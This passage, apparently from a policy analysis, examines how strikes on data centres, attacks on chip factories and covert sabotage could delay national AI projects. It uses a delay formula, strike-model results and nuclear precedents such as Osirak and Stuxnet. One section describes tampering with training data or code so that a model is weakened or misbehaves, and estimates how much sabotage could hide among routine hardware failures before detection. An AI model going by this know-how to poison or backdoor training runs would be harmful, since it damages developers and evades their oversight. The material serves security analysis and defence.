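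Ukraine's case has a similar gap. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told mitk.am that the strikes on Russian data centres probably broke humanitarian law, and warned of the risk to a world that depends more and more on digital services. Retaliation would not make the strikes lawful, because the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have a better argument if Yandex's machines were helping Russia's armed forces.

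An AI developer that works for its country's armed forces therefore gives an enemy a stronger legal case for bombing its data centres in a war. None of this would make it lawful to attack a foreign AI project in peacetime over what it might one day build, because the United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

### Insurers and investors

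The attacks have made it more expensive to build data centres in the Gulf. Before the war, the UAE needed about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt site, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. An analysis in Just Security estimated that a data centre in the UAE would now probably earn less than one in the United States, assuming a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computers, and an annual war insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the capital cost. The analysis describes these assumptions as relatively conservative. For a $30 billion project like Stargate UAE, the premium alone would be $150 million a year.

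Investors were calmer. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported in March that Amazon's share price had risen since the attacks. Some analysts expected Amazon's revenue to grow as customers paid to store their data in several places. The research firm DC Byte said that the war had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres, that the major workloads had moved elsewhere, and that no systemic weakness had emerged.

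DC Byte made that judgement less than three weeks after the first strikes. AWS had not yet lost its second zone in Bahrain, and did not admit to the permanent loss of data until September. A count of buildings also doesn't show how much depended on each one. Customers who used AWS in Bahrain lost the entire region, even if more than 200 other data centres in the Gulf still worked.

Some people still think the Gulf is a good place to invest in AI. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, rejects the idea that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory. The US government has not been deterred either, and in July it lifted restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE. Just Security's contributors criticised the decision, partly because it encourages construction within easy range of Iranian drones and missiles. The Council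 on Foreign Relations expects the region to remain risky for data centres long after the war ends, and doubts that any cloud company can reasonably promise its customers otherwise.

### Damage, backups and spare capacity

It is hard to tell which kind of damage mattered most, because AWS mentioned structural, power and water damage together and the Russian companies have revealed very little. A power failure can stop the whole site, and water from firefighting can ruin equipment the explosion did not damage. 박 argues that power and cooling systems are easier to attack than the server rooms. A site that has lost only its power equipment should be cheaper to repair, since its chips and data may have survived.

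Some of the backups failed because of how AWS had arranged them. Keeping two copies in separate zones works well against accidents. If each zone fails on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will be down on only one day in a million. In a war the failures are not independent, because the same enemy can attack both zones. In Bahrain the two zones failed within weeks of each other. Copies in another country were much safer, as MiroHost's clients and most of AWS's customers found. Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox told Stokel-Walker that cloud companies already offer ways to spread work across regions, but many customers decline because of the cost and technical difficulty.

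An AI developer could easily follow MiroHost's example with its model weights, but doing the same with compute would be harder. A hosting company may be able to pay for twice the capacity it needs, but a second Colossus 2 would cost about $36 billion and sit idle unless an attack disabled the first. Cutting service to customers or renting compute would be cheaper, but both depend on spare capacity in places the attacker has not reached, which Russian companies lacked after October.

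Chips are also especially hard to replace in Russia. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian IT expert, told Reuters that buyers must find a seller who is not afraid of Western sanctions, then import the equipment through indirect routes at high cost. An American developer could order new chips openly from Nvidia, so Yandex's recovery will be a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI or Anthropic could rebuild.

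## How long would destroying data centres delay a project?

The attacks of 2026 closed some data centres for months. How long losing a site delays an AI project depends on how fast the project was growing and whether it can keep growing after the attack. A project that loses a site for six months may fall less than six months behind if it was about to install more chips than it lost.

### A formula for the delay

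Suppose a project has 1 unit of compute on the day of the attack, and that its compute would otherwise double every d months. Without the attack, it would have 2^(t/d) units after t months. If d is 10, for example, it would have 2 units after ten months and 4 after twenty.

The attacker destroys a share f of the compute, and the new chips keep arriving as planned. After t months the project has

2^(t/d) − f

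The delay, L, is how far back in the original schedule we have to go to find that amount of compute. The schedule had 2^((t − L)/d) at that earlier date, so

2^((t − L)/d) = 2^(t/d) − f

Dividing both sides by 2^(t/d) and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

L = −d · log2(1 − f · 2^(−t/d))

If a project's compute doubles every ten months and an attacker destroys 90 percent of it, the delay is about 33 months immediately after the attack, 7 months a year later and under 3 months after two years. The delay shrinks even though the project never replaces the destroyed chips, because they become a smaller share of the compute it would otherwise have had.

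The 33-month figure means that the project is left with the compute it had 33 months earlier. Because deliveries continue, it regains its old size sooner than that, after d · log2(1 + f) months, or about nine.

The ten-month doubling time is probably too long for current conditions. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, which is equivalent to doubling every 7.6 months. The table shows what happens after a project loses 90 percent of its compute if compute doubles every 7.6 months, every ten months, or much more slowly.

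| Doubling time | Delay at once | Delay after one year | Delay after two years | Time to regain the old size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 months | 25 months | 4 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| 10 months | 33 months | 7 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 24 months | 80 months | 35 months | 21 months | 22 months |

The faster a project adds chips, the less an attack would delay it. The same attack would therefore delay a project for longer in a country with a poor supply of chips. China's chipmakers are short of high-bandwidth memory, so a Chinese project might be closer to the bottom row than an American one.

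*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. The formula's estimate of 25 months for a tenfold loss is slightly above that range. The longer estimate makes sense, because a country that is behind can copy the leader's ideas, while a leader that loses its chips has nobody to copy.

### How much an attacker could destroy

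Few attacks on a single site would destroy close to 90 percent of a company's compute. At the end of 2025, Abilene had about 14 percent of the compute OpenAI used. If OpenAI's compute was growing as fast as the world's total, losing the site would have set it back by less than two months. Losing New Carlisle, which had about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute, would have set Anthropic back by five or six months at first, but a year later it would have been less than two months behind. Only SpaceXAI, with about 90 percent of its compute in Memphis, would have faced the losses in the table.

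Destroying 90 percent of a whole country's compute would take far more attacks. The 86 sites on Epoch AI's map in September 2026 held 44 percent of the world's AI compute. If American sites still have about three quarters of the world total, destroying all 86 would remove less than 60 percent of American compute, even if all of them were American. At the growth rate of 2025, that loss would cause a delay of about ten months at first and two or three months after a year.

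These results assume that the planned chips arrive and that there is a data centre to put them in. SpaceXAI might have been planning to put its next chips on the campus that had just burned down. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that how quickly a site starts running affects its profits more than energy costs or tax incentives do. It estimates that a year's delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Owners therefore have a strong reason to rebuild quickly, but the permits and grid queues that delay new sites could also delay the replacements, unless the government lets owners skip them.

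The formula also assumes that the project cannot replace its lost chips by ordering extra ones, which looks realistic at the moment. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that company leaders consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the limit on how fast they can add compute. Competition for chips is also strong. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that demand for AI models' output is growing roughly tenfold a year. A rich company could still recover faster by outbidding others for chips, which would slow their recovery.

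### The 2026 strike model

The formula counts only compute, not improvements in software. A more detailed 2026 model of strikes on American and Chinese AI compute estimates how long an attack would delay two milestones: AI that is better than the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which counts improvements in software as well as hardware. If researchers find a way to train an equally good AI system with half the calculations, each chip counts double. Each milestone is a level of effective compute that a country's leading developer has to reach.

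The modellers took their other inputs from existing work:

- The growth of world compute comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress.
- The division of chips between countries and sites comes mainly from Epoch AI's data. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute, which falls to 9 percent by the date of the attack because the modellers expect it to lose some of its access to foreign chips.
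- The speed of software progress comes from the AI Futures Project's own model, in which more compute lets researchers run more experiments and find better methods.

The modellers then remove some of the compute, rerun the timeline and compare the dates. They try attacks of three sizes. A minimal attack hits either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain, and a medium attack hits both. A maximal attack destroys 90 percent of the country's compute, and then 90 percent of whatever the country adds each month.

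Attacks on data centres alone delay a project very little, even when they destroy 90 percent of the compute, because the planned new chips soon outweigh the loss. Attacking the supply chain alone can cause a delay nearly ten times as long. A medium attack doesn't increase that maximum delay by much, but it remains effective later in a project's development. A maximal attack works much better than the others because it stops the country from recovering.

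Overall, the modellers suggest treating an attack on compute as a delay of one to five years. In their scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never delays it by more than three years. They conclude that a state willing to keep racing after such an attack would eventually succeed.

They also expect the attacker to have to hit several dozen targets, counting both data centres and factories. That number may be too low, because a single target can have several buildings and power connections that the attacker has to hit separately, and because Epoch AI's map suggests that a few dozen sites hold a smaller share of the total than the model's extrapolation implies.

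Destroying the other's data centres would be harder for China than for the United States. China would have more sites to destroy, and its forces are less able to operate far from home. China also relies on imported Nvidia chips, so an attack on the factories that supply American companies would hurt its own projects. Both countries could retaliate, which is a large part of the argument over whether threats of sabotage are credible.

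### Why factories are a better target early on

An attack on chip factories prevents future compute from being made, so its effect on a project depends on how much more compute the project needs.

Suppose the world's compute keeps tripling every year. If a project will need its share of the total three years from now, the total will have grown 27-fold by then and about 96 percent of the necessary chips are still to come, so destroying the chip factories would be devastating. If the project needs only the compute it will have in four months, the total will grow by a factor of about 1.44, so nearly 70 percent of the chips are already installed, and some of the rest may be in warehouses or on their way to the site. Destroying the factories would then do much less damage.

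The modellers estimate that fewer than about ten plants make and package the most advanced AI chips, and that losing them would remove more than 90 percent of future compute for years.

The best time to attack the factories is before there is much evidence of danger, so leaders would have to start something close to a war over a forecast. According to Lawfare, it is debatable whether Xi Jinping and other top Chinese leaders think human-level AI is close, though faster progress in American labs could change their minds. If leaders waited until a system was clearly dangerous, its developer would probably have already installed most of the chips it needed. They would then have to attack the data centres, and there are many more of those than factories.

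### Giving the surviving chips to one company

A country that has lost most of its compute can still decide who uses the rest. In one version of the strike model, the government gives the leading developer 90 percent of the surviving chips and of all later deliveries, and the developer uses them all for AI research. This nearly cancels out the effect of a medium attack. After a weaker attack on the supply chain, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

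Some rough arithmetic shows how this can happen. American sites had perhaps 11.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, an estimate worked back from Epoch AI's figures for March 2026. An attacker who destroyed 90 percent of that would leave about 1.15 million. If the government then gave OpenAI 90 percent of the remainder, OpenAI would have about 1.04 million. It had been using only about 870,000 for research and training, so it would have more for that work after the attack than before.

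The attacker would have hit the largest sites first, so the surviving chips would be too scattered to be much use for a single large training run. Requisitioning them would deprive other companies of their computers and customers of their services, and owners might go to court. Still, a government that had just come under attack could probably requisition many of the chips quickly, especially if it had already drawn up the legal orders.

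A blockade or a limited strike could therefore backfire by leading to a single national project with more research compute than any company had before. Whether that happens depends more on what the victim's government does than on how many buildings the attacker destroys.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The strike model leaves out the economic shock of an attack. The paper predicts that investors and insurers would become much less willing to pay for data centres, but its delay estimates assume that the defending country spends whatever it takes to keep building on schedule. The simple formula makes the same assumption, which is easy to test there.

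If only a share g of the planned chips arrives after the attack, the project has (1 − f) + g · (2^(t/d) − 1) times its pre-attack compute after t months. The next table assumes that compute grows as it did in 2025, when it roughly tripled.

| Chips destroyed | Planned chips that arrive | Delay after one year | Delay after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | All | 2.0 months | 0.6 months |
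| 90 percent | All | 3.9 months | 1.2 months |
| None | Half | 4.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 90 percent | Half | 11 months | 8.6 months |
| 90 percent | None | 37 months | 49 months |

A project that lost no chips but received only half of what it had ordered would be slightly further behind after one year, and much further behind after two, than a project that lost 90 percent of its chips but received its full order. So an attack that frightened investors could do more harm through cancelled orders than through fire damage.

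There is some evidence about how investors react, but it is mixed. The UAE kept building Stargate after Iran's attacks, and Amazon's share price rose. But those attacks destroyed a tiny part of the world's compute, and investors could assume that American sites were safe. They might not stay calm if missiles were landing in Texas. Even then, a government that regarded AI as vital to winning the war might pay for the new data centres itself.

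Software progress matters as well. A related analysis used a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a company's progress would slow if it lost nine tenths of its compute for research and training and then got no more. In the median case, progress would be about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company can still improve its software. It does only a tenth as many calculations for training, but each calculation becomes more useful as its researchers find better methods. With fewer experiments, they find these methods more slowly. The company would lose relatively little if a tenfold cut in experiments slowed software progress by much less than a factor of ten. The slowdown would be closer to tenfold if good ideas were running out fast.

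This helps explain why delays in the strike model never exceed three years when a project is close to superintelligence. If superintelligence is six months away and progress becomes six times slower, those six months turn into three years. A project that is a year away would take six years. A country that kept receiving new chips would recover sooner.

In a harsher run of the strike model, the leading developer lost 90 percent of both its current and its future compute, and the attacker also hit the supply chain. An early attack delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years, but the delay fell towards six months as the attack moved closer to the end of training. The estimate of one to five years therefore fairly summarises the scenarios the modellers consider most relevant, but shorter and longer delays are possible.

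Nobody has good measurements of the software inputs. The analysts estimated how much research depends on experiments by polling AI researchers, and most of their uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is currently improving. They also treat training as one continuous run that a company can always resume. If an advance required training a new kind of model from scratch, a company with few chips would be delayed longer than they estimate.

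The modellers may overestimate the delays because of their growth forecast. The version Dean published in 2025 has world compute growing about 2.25-fold a year, which means doubling roughly every ten months. If compute keeps tripling every year instead, the country would recover sooner from a single attack on its data centres. But a successful attack on the factories would do more damage, because more of the future supply would depend on them.

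The strike model also leaves out attacks on people. Losing the researchers and engineers who know how to run a project's systems could slow the recovery even if new chips arrived on time. Others could learn from the surviving code and records, so the loss of expertise would probably not be permanent. Nuclear programmes provide some evidence on the effect of such losses, because states have attacked them by killing scientists as well as bombing buildings.

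### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have attacked each other's nuclear facilities since the Second World War, usually to delay a nuclear programme. Attacks on AI projects would also aim to cause delay. The early attempts show why an attacker may have to attack more than once. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos working with Britain damaged a plant in Norway that made heavy water for German nuclear research. The plant was running again within months. American bombers attacked it that November, and when the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

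The most disputed case is Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, before Iraq had started it up. Israel's government claimed that it had stopped Iraq from making atomic bombs there. Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

Dan Reiter, a political scientist, disputed that in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). He argued that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb, partly because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. If so, destroying it did not delay an Iraqi bomb by much. The attack may also have made Saddam Hussein more determined to build one.

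Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult route to a bomb, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium in a reactor. But Iraq had no real weapons programme before the attack, and it started a secret one in response. By 1991 it was close to being able to build a bomb, despite a lot of waste. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

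Osirak therefore doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the delay. Nobody knows when Iraq would have launched a serious weapons programme if Israel had left the reactor alone. If it never would have, the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer, even though it destroyed everything it was meant to.

Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 looks more successful. Its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar that American intelligence later identified as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared away the ruins. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

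As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor, so the delay became permanent. It is less clear whether the attack delayed a weapons programme. American officials were confident about the reactor but less confident that it was part of such a programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting the plutonium. Syria might also have abandoned the project anyway, since it depended on a foreign supplier and fell into civil war in 2011.

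Iran had a much larger programme when Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025. American forces hit the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Donald Trump said the attack had obliterated Iran's enrichment facilities. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, but the Pentagon soon claimed one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

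This dispute was partly about what to measure. Repairing a large underground plant could take years, but Iran might need only a small one to make material for a single bomb. It had already enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium to 60 percent, which is most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and inspectors could not account for all of it after the attack. Iran also suspended cooperation with the inspectors, which made later estimates less reliable. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, so neither attacker seems to have considered the matter settled.

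Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists during the June attack. Research described by Georgia Tech suggests that killing scientists can delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and may make the country want nuclear weapons more. The simultaneous bombing makes it hard to tell how much the killings alone delayed Iran's programme.

### What the wider record adds

A few famous cases could be misleading, so political scientists have tried to record every attack. Good Authority, a political science site, describes one dataset that was started after the 2007 attack on Syria and covers wartime and peacetime attacks since 1941.

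*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, examines when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. It finds little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive, and they would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough.

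A later team reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same result for the effect of past violent conflict between the two countries. This confirms the calculation but does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified each historical case correctly.

Such attacks are still relatively rare, as Fuhrmann points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, and states have often considered one without going ahead. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Attacks seem to have become more common recently. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* finds an overall upward trend in preventive attacks between 1942 and 2023, many of which the attackers did not openly admit.

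These datasets are better evidence of when states attack than of how much time they gain by attacking. *Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, examines the time gained. It counts only attacks meant to delay the other country's bomb, but the length of any delay still depends on a guess about what that country would have done otherwise. The strike model depends on the same kind of guess, with less history to base it on.

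### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear programme needs a certain amount of plutonium or enriched uranium, and if it loses its only reactor, it may have no other way to make plutonium. A leading AI project has many sites and keeps adding more. The compute an attacker destroys today may be a third or less of what the project would have had in a year, which is why the delay shrinks so quickly.

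Iraq could not buy a replacement for Osirak because France declined to supply one. American AI companies can buy chips from manufacturers that produce them continuously, and have paying customers who will finance new buildings. China's position is somewhat more like Iraq's, since it faces export controls and its own factories make fewer advanced chips, but its economy and chip industry are far larger than Iraq's ever were.

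The nuclear cases have no close equivalent to software. The nearest is Iran's enriched uranium, which took years to produce and fits in a small space. But any uranium an attacker destroys is gone, whereas a developer can keep backups of its weights and code. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* discusses a country that breaks an international agreement and gets its weights and research out just before others destroy its data centres. That country would start the race to rebuild with a decisive lead.

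The best-known strikes on nuclear programmes were against countries without nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the leading AI powers, China and the United States, both have them, and expresses doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme. Israel could attack Osirak with a handful of aircraft and expect Iraq to have no good way to retaliate. A campaign against several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country would risk nuclear retaliation, and the attacker might have to continue it for years to stop the victim from rebuilding.

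## Could a project be sabotaged without anyone noticing?

An attacker has less to fear from retaliation if the victim never realises there was an attack. A burning data centre would point to an attack, but if a model comes out of training a little worse than hoped, its developers may not suspect sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states could use covert sabotage to severely disrupt a rival's project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". They compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Stuxnet's record suggests that it is hard to do severe damage and stay hidden for long.

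### Ways to interfere

An attacker could tamper with training data or code so that the finished model is weaker or misbehaves in particular situations. They could also make the chips fail more often, which would slow training without changing the model. Interfering with power or cooling would also delay training, but Hendrycks and colleagues count that as open sabotage because the machines visibly stop.

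An insider could help with any of this. Some staff might do it for money or out of conviction, and an intelligence service could blackmail others. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention insiders at chip factories, who could damage the hardware before it reaches the developer.

### How much a training run can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage of a training run could go unnoticed because the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. Hardware also breaks often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, so one more caused by sabotage would not have stood out.

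Random failures could hide a small amount of sabotage for a month, but probably not for a year. Suppose a project has eight random failures a day, or about 240 a month, give or take 15. If a saboteur raises the rate by a tenth, the 24 extra failures that month could easily pass for bad luck. After a year there would be about 290 extra failures, more than five times the normal yearly variation, and engineers would have good reason to suspect something other than chance.

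The damage would also be small. Meta kept its run going more than 90 percent of the time, so with 10 percent more failures it would have lost less than another 1 percent, or under a day in a ninety-day run. Doubling the failures could take up to nine days, but the engineers would probably notice within a week. Real failures come in clusters, for instance when a batch of parts is faulty, so a saboteur may be able to cause somewhat more failures than this without being noticed.

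Damage to the model itself could matter more than lost time, but developers could detect some of it by comparing the model's overall performance with a forecast. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, using test runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. If a saboteur made the whole model worse, it would fall short of such a forecast. Individual skills are harder to forecast, so an attack that weakened only one of them would be more likely to go unnoticed.

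Checkpoints limit the loss from tampering, but less than they would after a bombing, because the newest ones may be spoiled too. If tampering starts on day 30 and the team discovers it on day 60, they have to go back to the day 30 checkpoint, losing thirty days plus the time it takes to find the cause. They also have to work out when the tampering began and remove any bad data or code, or the restarted run will go wrong in the same way.

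A developer can also repeat a random sample of training steps on separate machines and compare the results. If an attacker alters n steps and the developer repeats one step in a hundred, the chance of missing every altered step is 0.99^n. That is about 5 percent for 300 altered steps and about 90 percent for ten. But an attacker who alters only ten steps has to make bigger changes to do lasting harm, and other tests may detect those.

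This check misses faults in the data or the code, because both sets of machines will produce the same error. It can also miss small faults, because engineers have to tolerate the slight rounding differences that chips can produce from one run to the next.

### Stuxnet

The best-documented case of slow, secret sabotage is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, though neither government has officially admitted it. Stuxnet interfered with the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, its makers wanted to break the centrifuges gradually rather than all at once, so that engineers couldn't find the cause and the delay would help bring Iran back to negotiations.

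Preparations for the Stuxnet cyberattack took about two years. The attackers registered internet domains for the operation in November 2005 and tested the malware in the United States in early 2006. President George W. Bush approved the operation after seeing the results. The attack still needed an insider, a Dutch mole who secretly installed the malware in Iran in autumn 2007.

Stuxnet went undetected for nearly three years. Security researchers found it in June 2010, after it had spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash.

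It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's nearly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. This type of centrifuge often broke, but not usually in such numbers, and they named Stuxnet as a possible cause. Inspectors' figures show that the plant still produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009, though it might have produced even more without the attack.

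The attackers also seem to have become less careful. *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a technical analysis by Langner, a German expert on industrial control systems, compares an early, complex version of the attack with a simpler later one. Langner argues that the makers realised between 2008 and 2009 that they were running the first field experiment with a new kind of weapon, and speculates that by then they no longer worried much about discovery.

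The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Stuxnet was evidence against three common beliefs: that cyberattacks helped weak states against strong ones, that attack was getting easier than defence, and that anonymous attackers would make deterrence useless. He argued that Stuxnet slightly increased the power of states that were already stronger, and that it was so complicated to build that attack looked harder, and defence more feasible, than people had assumed. He also concluded that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, because a state that wants to do some harm then fears what would follow an open attack.

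That last point fits the United States and China well, since each has good reason to avoid bombing the other's data centres. The rest of the argument suggests that an AI project would be hard to stop this way. Stuxnet took two of the world's most capable intelligence powers years of work, and Iran's programme kept growing. According to the Hertie School's notice for one of his talks, Lindsay later came to see Stuxnet as part of two decades of secret campaigns. Judging it alone may therefore understate what repeated sabotage can do.

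An open attack on the same plant in April 2021 did far more damage in a single day. An explosion, widely attributed to Israel, destroyed the power supply at Natanz and damaged thousands of centrifuges. Iran knew immediately that it was under attack. Within days it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet, and it restricted inspectors' access.

Stuxnet had one effect that lasted after it was discovered. According to Zetter's Countdown to Zero Day, Iranian engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment, and could suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong. An AI developer that discovered tampering might face the same problem. With eight ordinary failures a day, it could lose more time investigating them than it had lost to the sabotage.

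### Malware that falsified calculations

Another program from the same period is closer to what sabotage of an AI project might look like, because it attacked calculations instead of machines. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that made small, systematic changes to the results of high-precision engineering software. Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the malware was built to tamper with simulations of explosions, almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research. The physicist David Albright told Zetter Zero Day that the evidence points to Iran as the target.

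The malware made simulated tests look less successful than they were, so engineers might waste months fixing a design that already worked. Albright thinks changes of 1 to 5 percent would not have looked unusual to them. He doubts the false numbers would have ended up in a real device, since the engineers would have kept getting bad results and trying again.

SentinelLABS points out that checking the calculations on a separate system would have defeated the attack. But fast16 could spread to other computers on the same network, which would then produce the same wrong answers. An AI developer that wants to check its training runs would need machines that an intruder in the main cluster can't reach.

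Fast16 stayed hidden much longer than Stuxnet. Someone uploaded a copy to a public malware database in 2017 and a researcher found it there in 2019, but nobody publicly explained what it did until 2026. It is not clear whether the victims ever noticed it, or how much time they lost.

The attackers needed ongoing information about their target. Symantec's researchers noticed that the attackers had added support for different versions of the simulation software out of order, which suggests that someone was telling them which version the engineers were using. Someone sabotaging an AI project would probably need the same, because AI developers often change their training code and hardware.

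### Hackers in infrastructure and at suppliers

US agencies warn that state-sponsored hackers are already inside American infrastructure networks. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers and owners by the law firm WilmerHale, says the hackers are positioning themselves to cause disruption in a major crisis or conflict. It advises data centre operators to look for signs of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, and to check whether outsiders can reach the systems that control power and cooling.

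Such attacks can do physical damage. WilmerHale reports that in October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing shops to throw food away. The shops found out quickly, as a data centre would if its cooling failed. The official warnings are therefore better evidence that China could shut down American data centres in a war than that it could spoil a model in peacetime without anyone noticing.

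Attackers have also targeted companies that AI developers depend on. The Center for AI Safety's spring 2026 newsletter, *AISN #71*, describes a wave of attacks on the industry's software infrastructure that stole private data and put backdoors on developers' computers. Google's threat researchers attributed one of the largest to hackers linked to North Korea. Hackers also stole and auctioned data from Mercor, a $10 billion company that supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor paid a ransom, according to a person familiar with the matter.

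The known motive in these cases was money or information, but a saboteur could use the same access. The Center for AI Safety notes that the stolen Mercor data could help someone impersonate the experts the company hires, and an impostor could then submit bad training data. A backdoor on an engineer's computer might let an intruder change code as well as copy it.

This problem predates 2026. A specialist interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* said that software libraries used by leading labs had been compromised in at least several incidents, either by foreign intelligence services or by accident. The study recommends a fast official review of the libraries that AI developers use, similar to the approval process for military software. No AI company comes close to controlling every step from mining the minerals to installing the parts, which a former intelligence official interviewed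 for the study called the only guaranteed protection against tampered hardware.

### Insiders

*America's Superintelligence Project* says that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. It points out that many of their researchers are Chinese nationals, and that the party uses family, financial and other ties to China to recruit sources, including US citizens. These claims rest largely on interviews, as does the study's warning about cheap physical attacks. Nationality alone is also very weak evidence that a particular person is a spy. A developer that excluded these researchers would lose much of its expertise and might still miss a well-paid saboteur with no connection to China.

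Theft by insiders is well documented. The same study mentions a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese companies, but it presents sabotage as something that might come next. In its scenario, an American lab gets close to superintelligence. China first steals what it needs to catch up, then begins to sabotage the lab in ways it can deny.

The closest well-known case of someone deliberately spoiling AI training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Fortune reported in October 2024 that ByteDance had confirmed firing an intern who "maliciously interfered" with its model training. ByteDance later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

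ByteDance alleges that a former intern tampered with a research team's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). He denied wrongdoing and blamed another intern, according to Marketing-Interactive. If the allegation is true, an intern without state backing interfered with training over several weeks. But ByteDance eventually noticed, and it says its official projects were unaffected.

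This is not evidence that a foreign state has degraded a training run for a leading model. But the lack of a famous case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because successful covert sabotage would stay hidden. Fast16, for example, took more than twenty years to come to light. A developer that found sabotage might also keep quiet to avoid alarming investors.

### AI as attacker and defender

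AI systems could make covert attacks cheaper. The Center for AI Safety cites a 2025 experiment in which language models did better at real-world hacking than many human professionals. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a restricted-access model that had found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. An attacker can also run many copies of a model at once, and so probe far more of the AI industry's software than a human team could.

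WilmerHale assessed in November that AI tools can expand what attackers are able to do, especially less sophisticated groups that don't work for a state. That could matter more for crude attacks than for another Stuxnet. Someone who wants to damage a model without being caught has to understand how its developer trains it, and much of that information is not public. AI could still help by reading stolen code and documents much faster than a person could.

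Defenders can use the same abilities. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic planned to use Mythos to protect important software before such hacking skills became widespread. AI also helped expose fast16 after the researchers had failed for years to work out what it did.

At an AI developer, such a system may be most useful for reviewing changes to the training code. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that, according to lab insiders, AI was already writing as much as half of their lab's code in February 2025. The more code AI writes, the less of it people are likely to read closely, and the more places there are to hide a harmful change. An AI reviewer could read all of it, but its reviews could be trusted only if nobody had tampered with it.

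Leading developers can use their best models for defence before outsiders have access to them. They would lose this advantage if an intruder stole the weights first.

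## Could a project be cut off from chips, power or parts?

Governments already openly interdict AI projects. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and China has restricted exports of metals that chipmakers use. In 2026 Texas delayed data centres in the state by pausing grid connections and permits.

### How the US controls work

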